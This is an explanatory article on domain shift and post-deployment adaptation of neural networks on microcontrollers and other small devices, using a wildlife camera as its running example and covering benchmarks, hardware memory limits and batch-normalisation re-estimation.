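# Domain shift and post-deployment adaptation of neural networks on resource-constrained hardware

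## What are domain shift and resource-constrained hardware?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers that its developers fitted to examples, called training data. Domain shift is a difference between the training data and the data the network processes in use, and it usually makes the network less accurate. When a network runs on a server, engineers routinely fix this by collecting fresh data, retraining the network and replacing the old version. But many networks now run on resource-constrained hardware, such as a wristband, a vibration sensor bolted to a pump or a camera strapped to a tree. These devices have a battery, perhaps a few hundred kilobytes of memory and no dependable connection, so the same fix may need more memory, time or energy than they have.

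Running neural networks on the smallest of these devices is called tiny machine learning, or TinyML. *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (2025) describes the traditional workflow as training a model on powerful servers and shipping a static, optimised version to the device. Post-deployment adaptation covers attempts to let the model change after deployment.

A wildlife camera will serve as a running example. Ecologists leave motion-triggered cameras (camera traps) in remote places for months, and a neural network sorts the pictures by species. Sometimes the network runs on the camera itself. TrailGuard AI, one of the systems in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026), uses a processor inside the camera housing to detect tigers and people, and sends an alert about 30 seconds after something triggers the camera.

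A classifier can become less accurate when the camera moves to a new place. In *Scout*, Rastikerdar, Guan and Ganesan (2026) report that SpeciesNet, a classifier with more than 2,000 labels, is right 93.7% of the time at Serengeti sites covered by its training data, but 69.2% of the time at Nkhotakota sites absent from that data, although it has a label for every species in the test. The two places have different mixes of animals, so some of the gap may come from harder species rather than unfamiliar surroundings. Surroundings clearly matter, though. Beery, Van Horn and Perona showed that testing on held-out pictures from the training cameras substantially overstates accuracy at new locations. The main reason, according to *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), is that a fixed camera repeatedly photographs the same background, which the network learns to exploit.

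### Source, target and the kinds of shift

Write x for an input (a photograph, or a second of accelerometer readings) and y for its correct label. The source distribution p_S(x, y) is the probability of each pairing of input and label in the source data, meaning the training data. The target distribution p_T(x, y) is the same thing for the target data, which the device meets after deployment. Domain shift means that p_S and p_T differ. Any such distribution factors in two ways:

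p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

Here p(x) is how common each input is, and p(y | x) is how likely each label is given the input. Similarly, p(y) is how common each label is, and p(x | y) is how likely each input is given the label. In the standard kinds of shift, one factor changes while the other factor in the same product stays fixed.

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while the relationship between inputs and labels, p(y | x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then has to work at night. The brightness and contrast of the images change, but the correct label for a zebra is still "zebra".

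In label shift, classes become more or less common but each class still looks the same, so p(y) changes while p(x | y) does not. This is roughly what happens when a migrating herd passes a fixed camera. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, uses the example of diagnosis, where a disease can become more common without its symptoms changing.

Concept shift changes the meaning of the labels, so p(y | x) changes while p(x) stays the same. For example, the same photograph of a large deer could be labelled "elk" in British English and "moose" in Canadian English. Rastikerdar and colleagues encountered this problem in practice, and their system asks for scientific names because common names can refer to different species in different regions.

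Terminology varies across the literature. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) uses "prior probability shift" for label shift, and notes that concept shift is also called "concept drift", a phrase that has a different meaning in the next part of this section. Some writers also count the appearance of a new class as label shift, which is a much harder case because a classifier has no score for an animal it has no label for.

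These distinctions determine what a device could fix without labelled data. Without some assumption about how p_S and p_T are related, a device cannot adapt from unlabelled data, even in principle. For example, if the labels "cat" and "dog" were swapped while the images stayed the same, no amount of unlabelled data would reveal the change.

Under covariate shift, by contrast, the standard remedy is to retrain on the source data with each example weighted by p_T(x) / p_S(x), so that pictures resembling those from the new site count for more. Estimating this ratio requires pictures from the new site but no labels for them. The method fails when the new site produces inputs that the source never could have, because their weight would be infinite.

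Correcting label shift takes even less computation, because the method uses the classifier's outputs instead of the high-dimensional inputs. Suppose a camera's classifier labels 90% of real zebras and 20% of real wildebeest as "zebra", and at the new site it labels 34% of all pictures as "zebra". If z is the true share of zebras, then 0.9z + 0.2(1 − z) = 0.34, and z is 0.2. With many species, the same reasoning gives a system of linear equations. The method assumes that the classifier is reasonably accurate to begin with, that the new site has no new species, and that the label shift assumption holds. Dive into Deep Learning calls the last of these three assumptions the strongest. For severe concept shift, the textbook offers little beyond collecting new labels and training again.

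When someone moves a camera to another reserve, most of these shifts happen together. The background, light and mixture of species all change, and a few species may be unfamiliar. The clean cases are therefore better thought of as parts of a combined shift.

### One change, or many

These definitions compare two fixed distributions and leave out time. *What changes after deployment?* (Pavan, Pezzarossa and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 70 works on TinyML on-device learning, meaning learning that runs on the deployed device itself, and sorts them by when the data change. Let T be the moment of deployment and p_t the distribution at time t. Pavan et al. assume that p_t is constant before T.

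In the single-change regime, the distribution changes once, at T, and is stable from then on. The camera moves to its new tree, which then stays the same. The paper's example is a voice-controlled device that learns its owner's chosen wake word during set-up and needs no further adaptation.

In the concept drift regime, the distribution continues to change after T, often and unpredictably. The aim is to adapt quickly to each change and discard knowledge that no longer applies. One example is a pressure sensor whose readings drift as its environment changes.

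The continual learning regime has the same formal definition as concept drift, but it assumes that changes are rarer, that they bring new classes or tasks, and that the old ones still matter. For example, a brain-machine interface that learns a new motor command should not lose the earlier ones. Losing them is called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers therefore evaluate the two regimes differently. For drift, they usually test the model on each new sample before training on it, and keep a running average of the results. For continual learning, they keep a test set for every past distribution and retest the model on it.

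So the designer, not the data, draws the line between the last two regimes, and some cases, such as seasons, are hard to place. A camera that discards what it learned last winter will need it again next winter. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) examines changes over time in records from 546 cameras that never moved. It divides each camera's pictures into intervals of about a month and finds that both the backgrounds and the mixture of species shifted markedly from one interval to the next. On twenty of these cameras, a general-purpose biological model averaged 75.8% accuracy with no adaptation. After plain retraining on all the labelled pictures so far, it averaged 53.2% on the following interval, while a more careful training method raised this to 82.2%. The difficulty arose partly because some species had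 hardly appeared yet and partly because the next month differed from the last.

Pavan and colleagues exclude cases where conditions don't change after deployment, because they argue that collecting more labelled data and retraining offline would then achieve the same gain as adapting the deployed model, and more reliably. Offline retraining also lets someone check the new model before it goes into service, which matters a lot where safety rules apply.

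### The working parts of a network

A network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's numbers. The weights are the adjustable multipliers in those computations. An activation is a layer's output for a given input. In the wildlife camera, an early activation might be a stack of maps marking edges in the photograph, and the last might be a short list of scores, one per species. Inference is running the network forwards to get an answer.

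Training measures error with a loss, a single number for how bad a prediction is, given the correct label. The gradient lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. Training repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute the gradient, works backwards from the loss through the layers. It requires the activations from the forward pass, so the device must store them.

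A batch normalisation layer rescales each feature using a mean and a variance, then applies a learned scale and offset. In an ordinary deployed network, the mean and variance come from the source data, so they no longer match the inputs when those change. *Energy-Aware Deep Learning on Resource-Constrained Hardware* (Millar, Haddadi and Madhavapeddy, 2025) reports that these layers typically contain under 1% of a network's parameters.

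Two common ways to compress a network are quantisation and pruning. Quantisation stores the network's numbers with fewer bits. Using 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers, for example, cuts the memory they need to a quarter. Pruning removes redundant weights or whole parts of the network. Neither guarantees a proportional saving in energy, because much of the energy is used to move data. Fetching a value from memory far from the processor may use 10 to 100 times as much energy as doing arithmetic on it. In one breakdown that Millar and colleagues cite, computation accounted for only 10% of the energy used by the image network GoogLeNet.

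### The hardware

"Resource-constrained" covers a wide range of hardware. Pavan and colleagues sort the chips in their survey into ultra-constrained processors, standard microcontrollers and parallel low-power platforms. A microcontroller (MCU) is a low-power chip that combines a processor and memory. The figures for other devices come from their makers. STMicroelectronics' *Explore the intelligent sensor processing unit (ISPU)* covers a processor built into a motion sensor, and its *STM32N6* covers a top-end microcontroller. Raspberry Pi and NVIDIA provide the figures for small single-board computers and modules.

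| Class | Working memory (RAM) | Clock | Power | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-sensor processor (ISPU) | 8 kB for data, 32 kB for the program | 5–10 MHz | about 1 mW | STMicroelectronics, Pavan and colleagues |
| Cortex-M0 microcontrollers | 20–264 kB | 48–133 MHz | 10–50 mW | Pavan and colleagues |
| Cortex-M4 and M7 microcontrollers | 60–512 kB | 64–480 MHz | 20–60 mW (M4), 100–600 mW (M7) | Pavan and colleagues |
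| Parallel low-power chips (GAP9, VEGA, Mr. Wolf) | 15 kB–64 MB | 100–400 MHz | 10–66 mW | Pavan and colleagues |
| Microcontroller with neural accelerator (STM32N6) | 4.2 MB | 800 MHz | not stated | STMicroelectronics |
| Raspberry Pi 5 | 1–16 GB | 2.4 GHz | not stated | Raspberry Pi |
| Jetson Orin Nano | 4–8 GB | 1.7 GHz | 7–25 W | NVIDIA |

Memory grows by a factor of up to a million from the top row to the bottom. The milliwatt figures for the in-sensor processor and the Cortex-M chips are estimates from datasheets, because the surveyed works on those chips did not measure active power. The ranges for microcontrollers and parallel chips cover only the chips that researchers have used.

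The in-sensor processor sits in the same 2.5 by 3 mm package as the accelerometer and gyroscope, so raw readings need not leave the sensor. The Cortex-M0 has no hardware unit for floating-point arithmetic, which makes ordinary training difficult. The Cortex-M4 and M7 usually have one, and Pavan and colleagues consider backpropagation feasible on them if the programmer limits memory use. The parallel chips have a cluster of up to nine small cores that share memory, and they do more work per unit of energy than a single fast core. They are also harder to program and cost more. According to the survey, they have no off-the-shelf development kit, so most of the research on them comes from groups with links to the chips' developers.

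Microcontrollers with a neural accelerator are the part of the market that is changing quickly. *Infineon pairs dual NPUs for edge AI* (Peddie, 2026) describes four new families that run vision and voice models at milliwatt power without external memory. None of the works in the survey involved training on a chip of this kind. Pavan and colleagues attribute this mostly to the software tools for these accelerators, which support inference but not gradient computation. Pereira Martins and Kobylinska (2026), in *Die NPU zieht in den Microcontroller*, point out that even for inference, no datasheet shows whether a given model will fit in memory alongside its inputs, its activations and the rest of the firmware.

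Raspberry Pi and Jetson boards are closer to small desktop computers than to microcontrollers, and the survey excludes them unless a work is explicitly designed around microcontroller limits. In many papers, "edge" adaptation refers to adaptation on boards of this size. Rastikerdar and colleagues ran their wildlife classifier on a Jetson Orin Nano, but even then a cloud service retrained the models and sent the finished versions to the device.

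### Why RAM is the limit

A small device has two kinds of memory. Flash keeps its contents without power and holds the program and any weights that will not change. RAM holds whatever the processor is working on. Pavan and colleagues state the condition for feasibility as M_A ≤ M_D at every instant after deployment, where M_D is the device's RAM and M_A is the memory the whole adaptive system needs. A method whose peak use exceeds M_D, even for a millisecond, is therefore infeasible even if its average use is below M_D.

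They break the requirement into four terms:

M_A = M_R + M_B + M_L + M_f

M_R is the memory needed to turn raw input into compact features, M_B to store examples until the learning step, M_L to run the learning procedure and M_f to hold the classifier being updated. All four can be in RAM together during learning, whereas inference on a static model needs no example buffer and can discard each activation once the later layers that use it have run.

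A 96 by 96 pixel greyscale image takes 9,216 bytes at one byte per pixel, so the in-sensor processor's 8 kB data memory cannot hold even one. A microcontroller with 256 kB could hold 28, but would have no room left for the network. A hundred training images would need about 900 kB. If a frozen network instead reduces each image to 128 one-byte features, a hundred examples take under 13 kB, and the frozen weights can stay in flash.

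This is roughly why the dominant design in the survey keeps a pre-trained network fixed and trains only a small classifier on its output. None of the application-oriented systems that learn once from a collected batch trained the whole network on the device.

Published memory figures are somewhat suspect for the same reason. The buffer is often the largest of the four terms, but many works report only the classifier and the learning procedure. Most also treat the chip's entire RAM as available, although firmware uses some of it. Buying a bigger chip is not always an easy solution either. In spring 2026, Raspberry Pi reported that the price of the memory chips on its larger boards had risen seven-fold in a year.

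### What people have tried

The most common application in the survey is keyword spotting, in which a device listens for a few spoken commands. Researchers have adapted these systems to a particular speaker, to the background noise of a particular room, and to new words that the owner records a few times. Biosignals also suit adaptation, because bodies differ. The position of electrodes that read muscle activity also varies between sessions, so a gesture recogniser tuned in one session does worse in the next. Other monitors learn the normal heart rhythm of one patient or the normal behaviour of one fan. Chowdhary and Saha (2023) trained a personalised gesture classifier from scratch within 8 kB.

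Cereda and colleagues (2024) adapted a human pose estimation network to a new environment, running the adaptation aboard a nano-drone. A second sensor, needed only during adaptation, supplied the training signal, so nobody had to label the data.

In nearly all of these applications, the data change only once. Sensor calibration is the only real application that Pavan and colleagues found under concept drift, and for continual learning they found brain-machine interfaces and activity recognition. Ultra-constrained chips are also used almost only where the data change once, while most continual learning work, which has to store past examples, uses parallel chips.

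Papers that propose new methods, by contrast, mostly test on image collections such as CIFAR-10 (small pictures of everyday objects), MNIST (handwritten digits) or sets of flowers, cars and pets. To study drift in images, they typically add artificial corruptions to a standard set. Only keyword spotting and, to a lesser degree, activity recognition appear consistently in both groups. Pavan and colleagues see two causes for this difference: image classification is mostly too demanding for useful products on current microcontrollers, and the tasks that do fit, such as calibration and biosignals, have no shared benchmark.

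No application in the survey uses any of the techniques for reducing the resources backpropagation needs, although these techniques form the largest cluster of methods research. The survey attributes this to narrow optimisation of single components and an assumption that labelled data will be available. A more charitable explanation is that a frozen network with a small trainable classifier was good enough for recognising keywords and gestures, and that no task has yet needed the more efficient backpropagation. The survey cannot settle which explanation is right because its sources are hard to compare. Some report latency per sample, and others per batch, per epoch or per complete training run. None of the concept drift works reports energy use, even though a device adapting to concept drift spends energy on updates throughout its working life.

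## What happens when deployed data differ from training data?

When the data a deployed network receives differ from its training data, it usually keeps running normally but gives more wrong answers. Researchers measure the increase mainly by corrupting ordinary test data or by collecting test data from places, people or times that the training data did not cover.

### Testing with damaged pictures

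*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a damaged copy of the test pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each picture is damaged by 15 types of corruption at five severities, which gives 75 versions. CIFAR-10-C does the same for the small pictures of CIFAR-10. The corruptions are noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital effects (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Several imitate what happens in real cameras, where Gaussian noise can appear in low light and bit errors can cause impulse noise.

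For each corruption c, the benchmark compares a network's errors with those of AlexNet, an image network from 2012:

CE_c = (E_1,c + E_2,c + … + E_5,c) / (A_1,c + A_2,c + … + A_5,c)

E_s,c is the network's error rate at severity s, and A_s,c is AlexNet's. Dividing by AlexNet's errors adjusts for some corruptions, such as fog, being harder than others. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values, written as a percentage.

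An mCE therefore measures errors relative to AlexNet's. ResNet-50, a standard mid-sized network, had an mCE of 76.7, so it made roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet on damaged pictures. On clean pictures it made 55% as many (23.9% against 43.5%), so much of the progress on clean pictures had not carried over to damaged ones. SqueezeNet, a network designed to be small, was slightly more accurate than AlexNet on clean pictures but did worse on damaged ones, with an mCE of 104.4, so an engineer choosing between the two by clean accuracy would have picked the less robust network.

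These benchmarks isolate the effect of corruption because each corrupted picture keeps the content and label of the original, so any loss of accuracy must come from the corruption. This is a very clean form of covariate shift. The drawback is that little else changes. A zebra in ImageNet-C stands in front of the same trees as in the original picture, and the mix of animals stays the same. The benchmark also weights all 15 corruptions equally, although a camera in a desert may never record snow.

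### Testing with natural shifts

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020) assembled ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, including pictures from 323 camera traps, tissue slides from five hospitals, and satellite images from different years and regions. When a network trained on pictures from some camera traps classified pictures from others, its macro F1, a score out of 100 that gives rare species as much weight as common ones, fell from 47.0 to 31.0. On the tissue slides, accuracy at detecting tumours fell from 93.2% at the training hospitals to 70.3% at a new one.

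A drop like this can exaggerate the effect of the shift, because the new hospital's slides might be harder to classify. The comparison of SpeciesNet at Serengeti and Nkhotakota had the same problem. Where they have enough data, Koh and colleagues therefore prefer to train a second network on a mixture that includes some examples from the new place, and test both networks on the same new data. For wheat heads in photographs of fields, the network trained on some of the new region's fields scored 63.3% and the other scored 49.6%. Because the test pictures were identical, the 13.7-point gap must come from the training data. The headline figures for tissue slides and camera traps lack this control, although the many cameras in the camera-trap dataset were split at random, which should make the two groups about equally hard.

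WILDS can't show how often shifts do harm, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large drops in performance. They left out several realistic shifts that caused little loss, including a change of location for a network that recognised objects from vehicles. The causes of a drop are also hard to separate in a natural dataset, since several things usually change at once. Shifts can also compound. On the satellite images, the gap in accuracy between regions appeared only when the test images also came from later years.

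Good results on corrupted images are only weak evidence that a network will handle natural shifts. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks that resisted corruption still did badly on a different dataset, and a method that helped on a standard image collection consistently hurt performance on satellite images. They also tested three training methods meant to make networks robust before deployment. On camera-trap images, the best method raised the score from 31.0 to 32.8, and the worst lowered it to 15.1. The methods helped substantially only on a dataset of online comments. Newer methods may do better, but results like these are a large part of the case for adapting networks after deployment.

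### How much small networks lose

MobileNetV3-Large is a convolutional network designed for phones, so it is small for a current vision model but large for most microcontrollers. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) tested how well it classifies defects on industrial surfaces when images have a mixture of synthetic damage. It classified 99.26% of clean images correctly, 87.78% at a damage intensity of 0.3, 38.52% at 0.6 and 33.70% at 0.9. Most of the loss came between 0.3 and 0.6, so a test at 0.3 alone would have given little warning of it. The paper calls this a stress test and not evidence about factories, since nobody measured how often factory cameras produce images this bad.

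The type of damage matters as much as the amount. *uTHCD-C* (2026) tests networks on damaged images of handwritten Tamil characters and averages accuracy over five severities. EfficientNet, an efficient convolutional network, was right 96.5% of the time when the strokes were thinner than usual and 96.8% when the contrast changed, but only 71.5% with Gaussian noise and 13.4% with impulse noise. GoogLeNet did much better than EfficientNet on Gaussian noise (90.0%) but worse on defocus blur (35.3% against 49.1%). A designer therefore cannot choose between the two using a single robustness score. The choice depends on whether the device is more likely to have a noisy sensor or a badly focused lens.

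Compression can make a network either more or less robust to such damage, as Da Silva, Pereira and colleagues found for three convolutional networks (*Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs*, 2025).

### What scale and broad training data have changed

Large models trained on very broad image collections lose much less accuracy. The clearest evidence comes from *DINOv3* (2025), a family of vision models whose smaller models were trained to imitate one with about 7 billion parameters. Because the smaller models share a teacher, comparing them nearly isolates the effect of size. The table gives their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs with cleaned-up labels (ImageNet-ReaL), on paintings, sculptures and other renditions of the same classes (ImageNet-R), and on objects in unusual positions and surroundings (ObjectNet).

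| Model | Parameters | Billion operations per image | ImageNet-ReaL | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 21 million | 63 | 87.0% | 60.4% | 50.9% |
| ViT-B | 86 million | 216 | 89.3% | 76.7% | 64.1% |
| ViT-L | 300 million | 721 | 90.2% | 88.1% | 74.8% |
| ViT-H+ | 840 million | 1,903 | 90.3% | 90.0% | 78.6% |

The largest of these models beats the smallest by 3.3 points on ordinary photographs and by 27.7 points on ObjectNet. Testing only on familiar data would therefore wrongly suggest that the small model is nearly as good. *CNS-Bench* (2025) cautions that larger models do better under shift partly because they are more accurate to begin with, but a 3.3-point lead can't explain much of the 27.7-point gap.

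Using a larger model does not seem to help much without broader training data. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports that larger conventional classifiers did no better than smaller ones on the tissue slides from WILDS. On the satellite images, moving from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101 helped, but further increases in model size did not.

Broad training data make the old benchmarks harder to interpret, because pictures from the web already include plenty of blur, noise and compression (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025, *LAION-C*). A model trained on them may do well on ImageNet-C because it has already met these corruptions, not because it copes well with new ones. Li, Klein and colleagues therefore built a test from six very artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a picture from tiles of other pictures, and sorted the images into 16 broad classes. A ResNet-50 trained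 only on ImageNet averaged 19.9% accuracy, where guessing would give about 6%. A Wide ResNet-101, with roughly five times as many parameters but no broader data, averaged 21.4%. The best large model averaged 67.5%, compared with 55.2% for the best of 19 human participants, so the improvement in large models is at least partly real. The distinction may not matter to a device owner, because a network trained on fog is as useful in fog as one that generalises to it.

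Large models are still vulnerable to some changes in their input. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested nine openly available models that answer questions about pictures, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, under 133 alterations of varying type and severity. On MMBench, a test of visual understanding, most mild alterations lowered scores by a point or less. But each model lost between 26 and 34 points under its worst alteration, and the smallest Qwen model had a slightly smaller worst-case loss than the largest. How severe an alteration looked to people was a poor predictor of the loss. Strongly darkening the pictures lowered scores by 1.6 points on average, whereas mild frosted-glass blur lowered them by 8.1. Turning pictures upside down, as can happen when a camera is mounted on a ceiling, did more harm than 39 of the 42 corruptions at their highest severity.

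Small devices get less of this benefit, mostly because they can't hold the models. *DINOv3* offers ViT-S for resource-constrained devices and gives laptops as the example. At one byte per parameter, ViT-S's weights would take 21 MB, five times the RAM of the STM32N6, one of the largest microcontrollers in the previous section. Flash memory could hold the weights, but each image would still require 63 billion operations. *Dealing with Domain Shift under Resource Constraints*, a doctoral project description from the European research network ELLIS, says that robustness benefits from scaling up models and data, but that the limits of the device prohibit it.

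A small network can gain some robustness by learning from a large one. ConvNeXt-Base, a convolutional network with 89 million parameters, scored 57.3% on ImageNet-R after conventional training with labels. A version that learned from the DINOv3 teacher scored 77.2%, although it was slightly less accurate on ordinary photographs. On ObjectNet the gain was only 2.6 points. It is unclear how much of this improvement a network a thousand times smaller would retain. For many sensors, such as those that measure pump vibration, there are also no online collections of billions of labelled recordings to train on.

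### Why the failure is silent

Suppose fog settles in front of the wildlife camera's lens and mixes grey light into every pixel. If each pixel is 60% fog and 40% original scene, the difference between neighbouring pixels shrinks to 40% of what it was. Early layers use these differences to detect edges, so activations that measure edge strength shrink too, which can lead the network to a wrong answer.

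Take one such feature, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 on the source data. In the fog its mean is 4 and its standard deviation is 1.6. The batch normalisation layer still subtracts the source mean and divides by the source standard deviation, so an average value comes out as follows (ignoring the learned scale and offset):

clear: (10 − 10) / 4 = 0

fog: (4 − 10) / 4 = −1.5

Many networks then replace negative values with zero. On clear pictures, about half of this feature's values are positive and pass through unchanged. In fog almost none do, because zero now lies nearly four standard deviations above the mean. The next layer receives almost no signal from this feature, even though the zebra's stripes are still faintly visible. Other features shrink less, and a few may grow. The next layer therefore combines features in proportions that never occurred in training, and its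 own activations differ even more from those seen in training.

The last layer turns the final activations, h, into one score per species. Whether it favours zebra or wildebeest depends on the difference between two scores:

d = (w_zebra − w_wildebeest) · h + (b_zebra − b_wildebeest)

The w's are lists of weights and the b's are constants. The network scores zebra above wildebeest when d is positive, and the decision boundary is where d is zero. If fog moves h by an amount δ, then d changes by (w_zebra − w_wildebeest) · δ. A small movement straight across the boundary can therefore change the answer, while even a large movement parallel to it leaves d unchanged.

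Measuring how far features move therefore doesn't show how many errors a model makes. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) measures this movement in CLIP models, which learn from pictures with captions, and reports that the features of larger models generally move more under common alterations than those of smaller ones. If most of the extra movement doesn't cross a decision boundary, this result is compatible with the finding that larger models keep more of their accuracy.

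The network's confidence comes from the same scores. With two species, the usual formula gives zebra a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is the zebra score minus the wildebeest score. If d is 4, the network labels the picture zebra with 98% confidence. If fog pushes d to −4, it labels the picture wildebeest with the same confidence. The formula uses only d, so it doesn't measure how far the picture is from the training data. Some shifts bring the scores closer together, which lowers confidence, and a confidence threshold will catch only those cases.

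The device can't check its accuracy either, because that would require correct labels. Its logs would look much the same on the foggy day as on the day before, with the same running time and memory use and a plausible list of species. In a companion test, Hendrycks and Dietterich gave networks short sequences of pictures that differed only slightly from one another, and found that the networks often changed their answers. A device could detect such changes without labels, but it would miss errors that stayed the same from one picture to the next.

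The benefit of adaptation also depends on whether the input still contains the information needed for a correct answer, since no method can recover an object that fog has completely hidden. Li and colleagues tested this by training a large model on their distortions. Its accuracy on pictures redrawn as bent vertical lines rose from 51.2% to 93.6%, so most of the original errors came from unfamiliarity. When small stickers covered about 92% of the object, the same training raised accuracy only from 8.1% to 14.3%.

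### Did domain shift cause these failures?

Low accuracy in the field does not by itself show that domain shift is the cause. The comparison Koh and colleagues used for wheat can help test this. If training on data from the new conditions restores accuracy on the same test, the shift was probably the cause. They applied this reasoning to New York police records of people stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon, where models predicted much better for some racial groups and locations than for others. Training models specifically on the groups with the worst results did not reduce the gaps. Koh and colleagues concluded that shift was not responsible and that the data for those groups were probably noisier, perhaps because of biased policing.

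Wearable sensors that read brain signals provide strong evidence of domain shift between people and sessions, although the study described here had only five participants. In *BioTrain*, Wang, Jung and colleagues took a network that had learned a two-class task from other people's recordings and tested it on a new wearer. It was right 50.8% of the time, no better than chance. After further training on 80% of the wearer's first session, it was right on 86.4% of the rest. In tests on successive sessions, accuracy rose from 49.8% to 83.9%. The signals clearly contained information that the original network could not use. The evidence about physical causes is weaker. Wang and colleagues name sensor movement, sweat and changes in the electrical contact between electrode and skin, but their experiment does not separate these from each other or from ordinary differences between brains. The problem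 was also much milder for signals from eye movements, where an unadapted network chose correctly among 11 classes 78.1% of the time for a new wearer.

Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, are a less certain example of domain shift. *BoTTA* (Danilowski, Chatterjee and Ghosh, 2025) cites research suggesting that they may read too high in people with darker skin, which delayed care during the COVID-19 pandemic. High readings are particularly dangerous because the patient appears healthy and no alarm sounds. Domain shift could explain the error if manufacturers calibrated the devices mostly on people with lighter skin, but *BoTTA* mentions the case only as motivation and reports no recalibration experiment. Darker skin might also weaken the optical signal, in which case calibrating on a better mix of volunteers would solve only part of the problem. And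 a conventional oximeter applies a fairly simple calibration curve, not a neural network, so the case illustrates a risk for fitted models in general.

The same paper describes Indonesia's 2024 presidential election, in which software read handwritten vote counts from phone photographs taken at polling stations. The software misread many digits, and the wrong totals caused political turmoil. Danilowski and colleagues, citing another source, attribute the errors to shifts in conditions such as lighting and camera quality. That is plausible, since phones and rooms vary widely. But the paper gives no figures for accuracy on good photographs or after retraining, so unusual handwriting or a recogniser that was never accurate enough could equally explain the errors.

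For cameras in bad weather, the best evidence about what causes errors comes from simulation. *CrowdCC* (2026) tests 26 models that count people in pictures of crowds. Haze increased their counting error by 84% on average, Gaussian noise by 82%, and blurring the distant part of the scene by 99%. The cause is certain because the researchers altered the images themselves, but it is unclear how closely simulated haze resembles real haze and how often a working camera would encounter haze that thick. In the field cases, the conditions were real, but usually nobody ran the comparison that would identify the cause.

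### Why embedded use raises the stakes

An embedded device often acts on its network's answer at once, by braking, sounding an alarm or rejecting a part on a production line, whereas many wrong answers on a server sit in a database until someone reads them. Danilowski and colleagues make a similar point about phones and other edge devices, whose outputs go straight to a user or another system. If a wildlife camera sends a false alert about a tiger, a ranger wastes a journey but discovers the mistake. If the network labels a tiger as a deer, the camera sends no alert and nobody has a reason to check the image.

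Systems that must respond quickly can't use some of the usual safeguards against errors. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers two metres in a tenth of a second. If its vision system must answer within that time, it can't wait for a person to check a doubtful image or rely on a larger model in the cloud, which may reply too late or be out of reach. Retraining on a server takes even longer, and the old model keeps making the same errors until the update arrives. A device in a remote place may never receive it.

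Repeating predictions offers limited protection against domain shift. If each frame of a video had an independent 10% chance of error, a majority vote over five frames would be wrong less than 1% of the time. But fog affects all five frames in the same way, so the vote mostly repeats the same mistake. A second camera with the same network is little better as a backup, and fog can make a whole fleet of identical devices fail at the same time.

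How much accuracy loss is acceptable depends on the consequences of a device's errors. *RobustDefect-LLM* leaves open whether 87.78% accuracy would be acceptable in a factory, because that depends on the relative costs of passing a faulty part and rejecting a sound one. Average accuracy can also hide the most important errors. If tigers make up 1% of the pictures, a camera that misses every tiger can still be 99% accurate.

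## How can a network adapt without labels?

Test-time adaptation (TTA) changes a deployed model using only the unlabelled data it receives. For example, a wildlife camera in fog has no correct labels for its pictures, but the network's activations on them show how they differ from the training data. Each TTA method relies on its own assumption, such as that the network's confident answers are usually right, and can do harm when that assumption is false.

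### Re-estimating the normalisation statistics

The oldest of these methods changes only the batch normalisation layers. For each feature, such a layer computes

y = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

where x is the feature's value, μ and σ² are its mean and variance on the source data, γ and β are the learned scale and offset, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Practical Domain Adaptation*, proposed replacing μ and σ² with the feature's mean and variance on the target data. They called this AdaBN. It leaves all the weights alone, including γ and β.

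Suppose a feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in training, and fog halves all its values, so that the mean falls to 1 and the standard deviation to 0.5. With γ = 1 and β = 0, three typical pictures come out as follows:

| Picture | Value when clear | Normalised | Value in fog | Normalised with old statistics | Normalised with new statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak response | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
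| Average response | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Strong response | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

With the old statistics, all three foggy values are negative, so a network that replaces negative values with zero would lose them. The new statistics restore the clear-day values exactly. *FORGE* (Rehan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) proves that this works whenever a shift multiplies a feature by a positive constant and adds a second constant, even if the device knows neither. Real fog is less uniform, because it hides distant objects more than near ones.

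Li and colleagues hypothesised that a network's weights hold information about the labels, while its normalisation statistics hold information specific to the domain. In support, they showed that a linear classifier using only the statistics could tell almost perfectly whether a batch of pictures came from a curated photograph collection or from Bing image search. The gains in accuracy were modest. On pictures of office objects from three sources, average accuracy rose from 75.5% to 76.7%, although it fell slightly for three of the six pairs of sources.

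Re-estimation helps far more against image corruption. Rehan and colleagues tested ResNet-20, a network small enough for a microcontroller, on the most severe corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. Re-estimating the statistics raised its average accuracy from 50.1% to 70.7%. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 78.6% on low-contrast images, which are close to the multiply-by-a-constant case. Accuracy fell from 69.0% to 66.2% on JPEG-compressed images, which the network already handled fairly well.

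### Making predictions more confident

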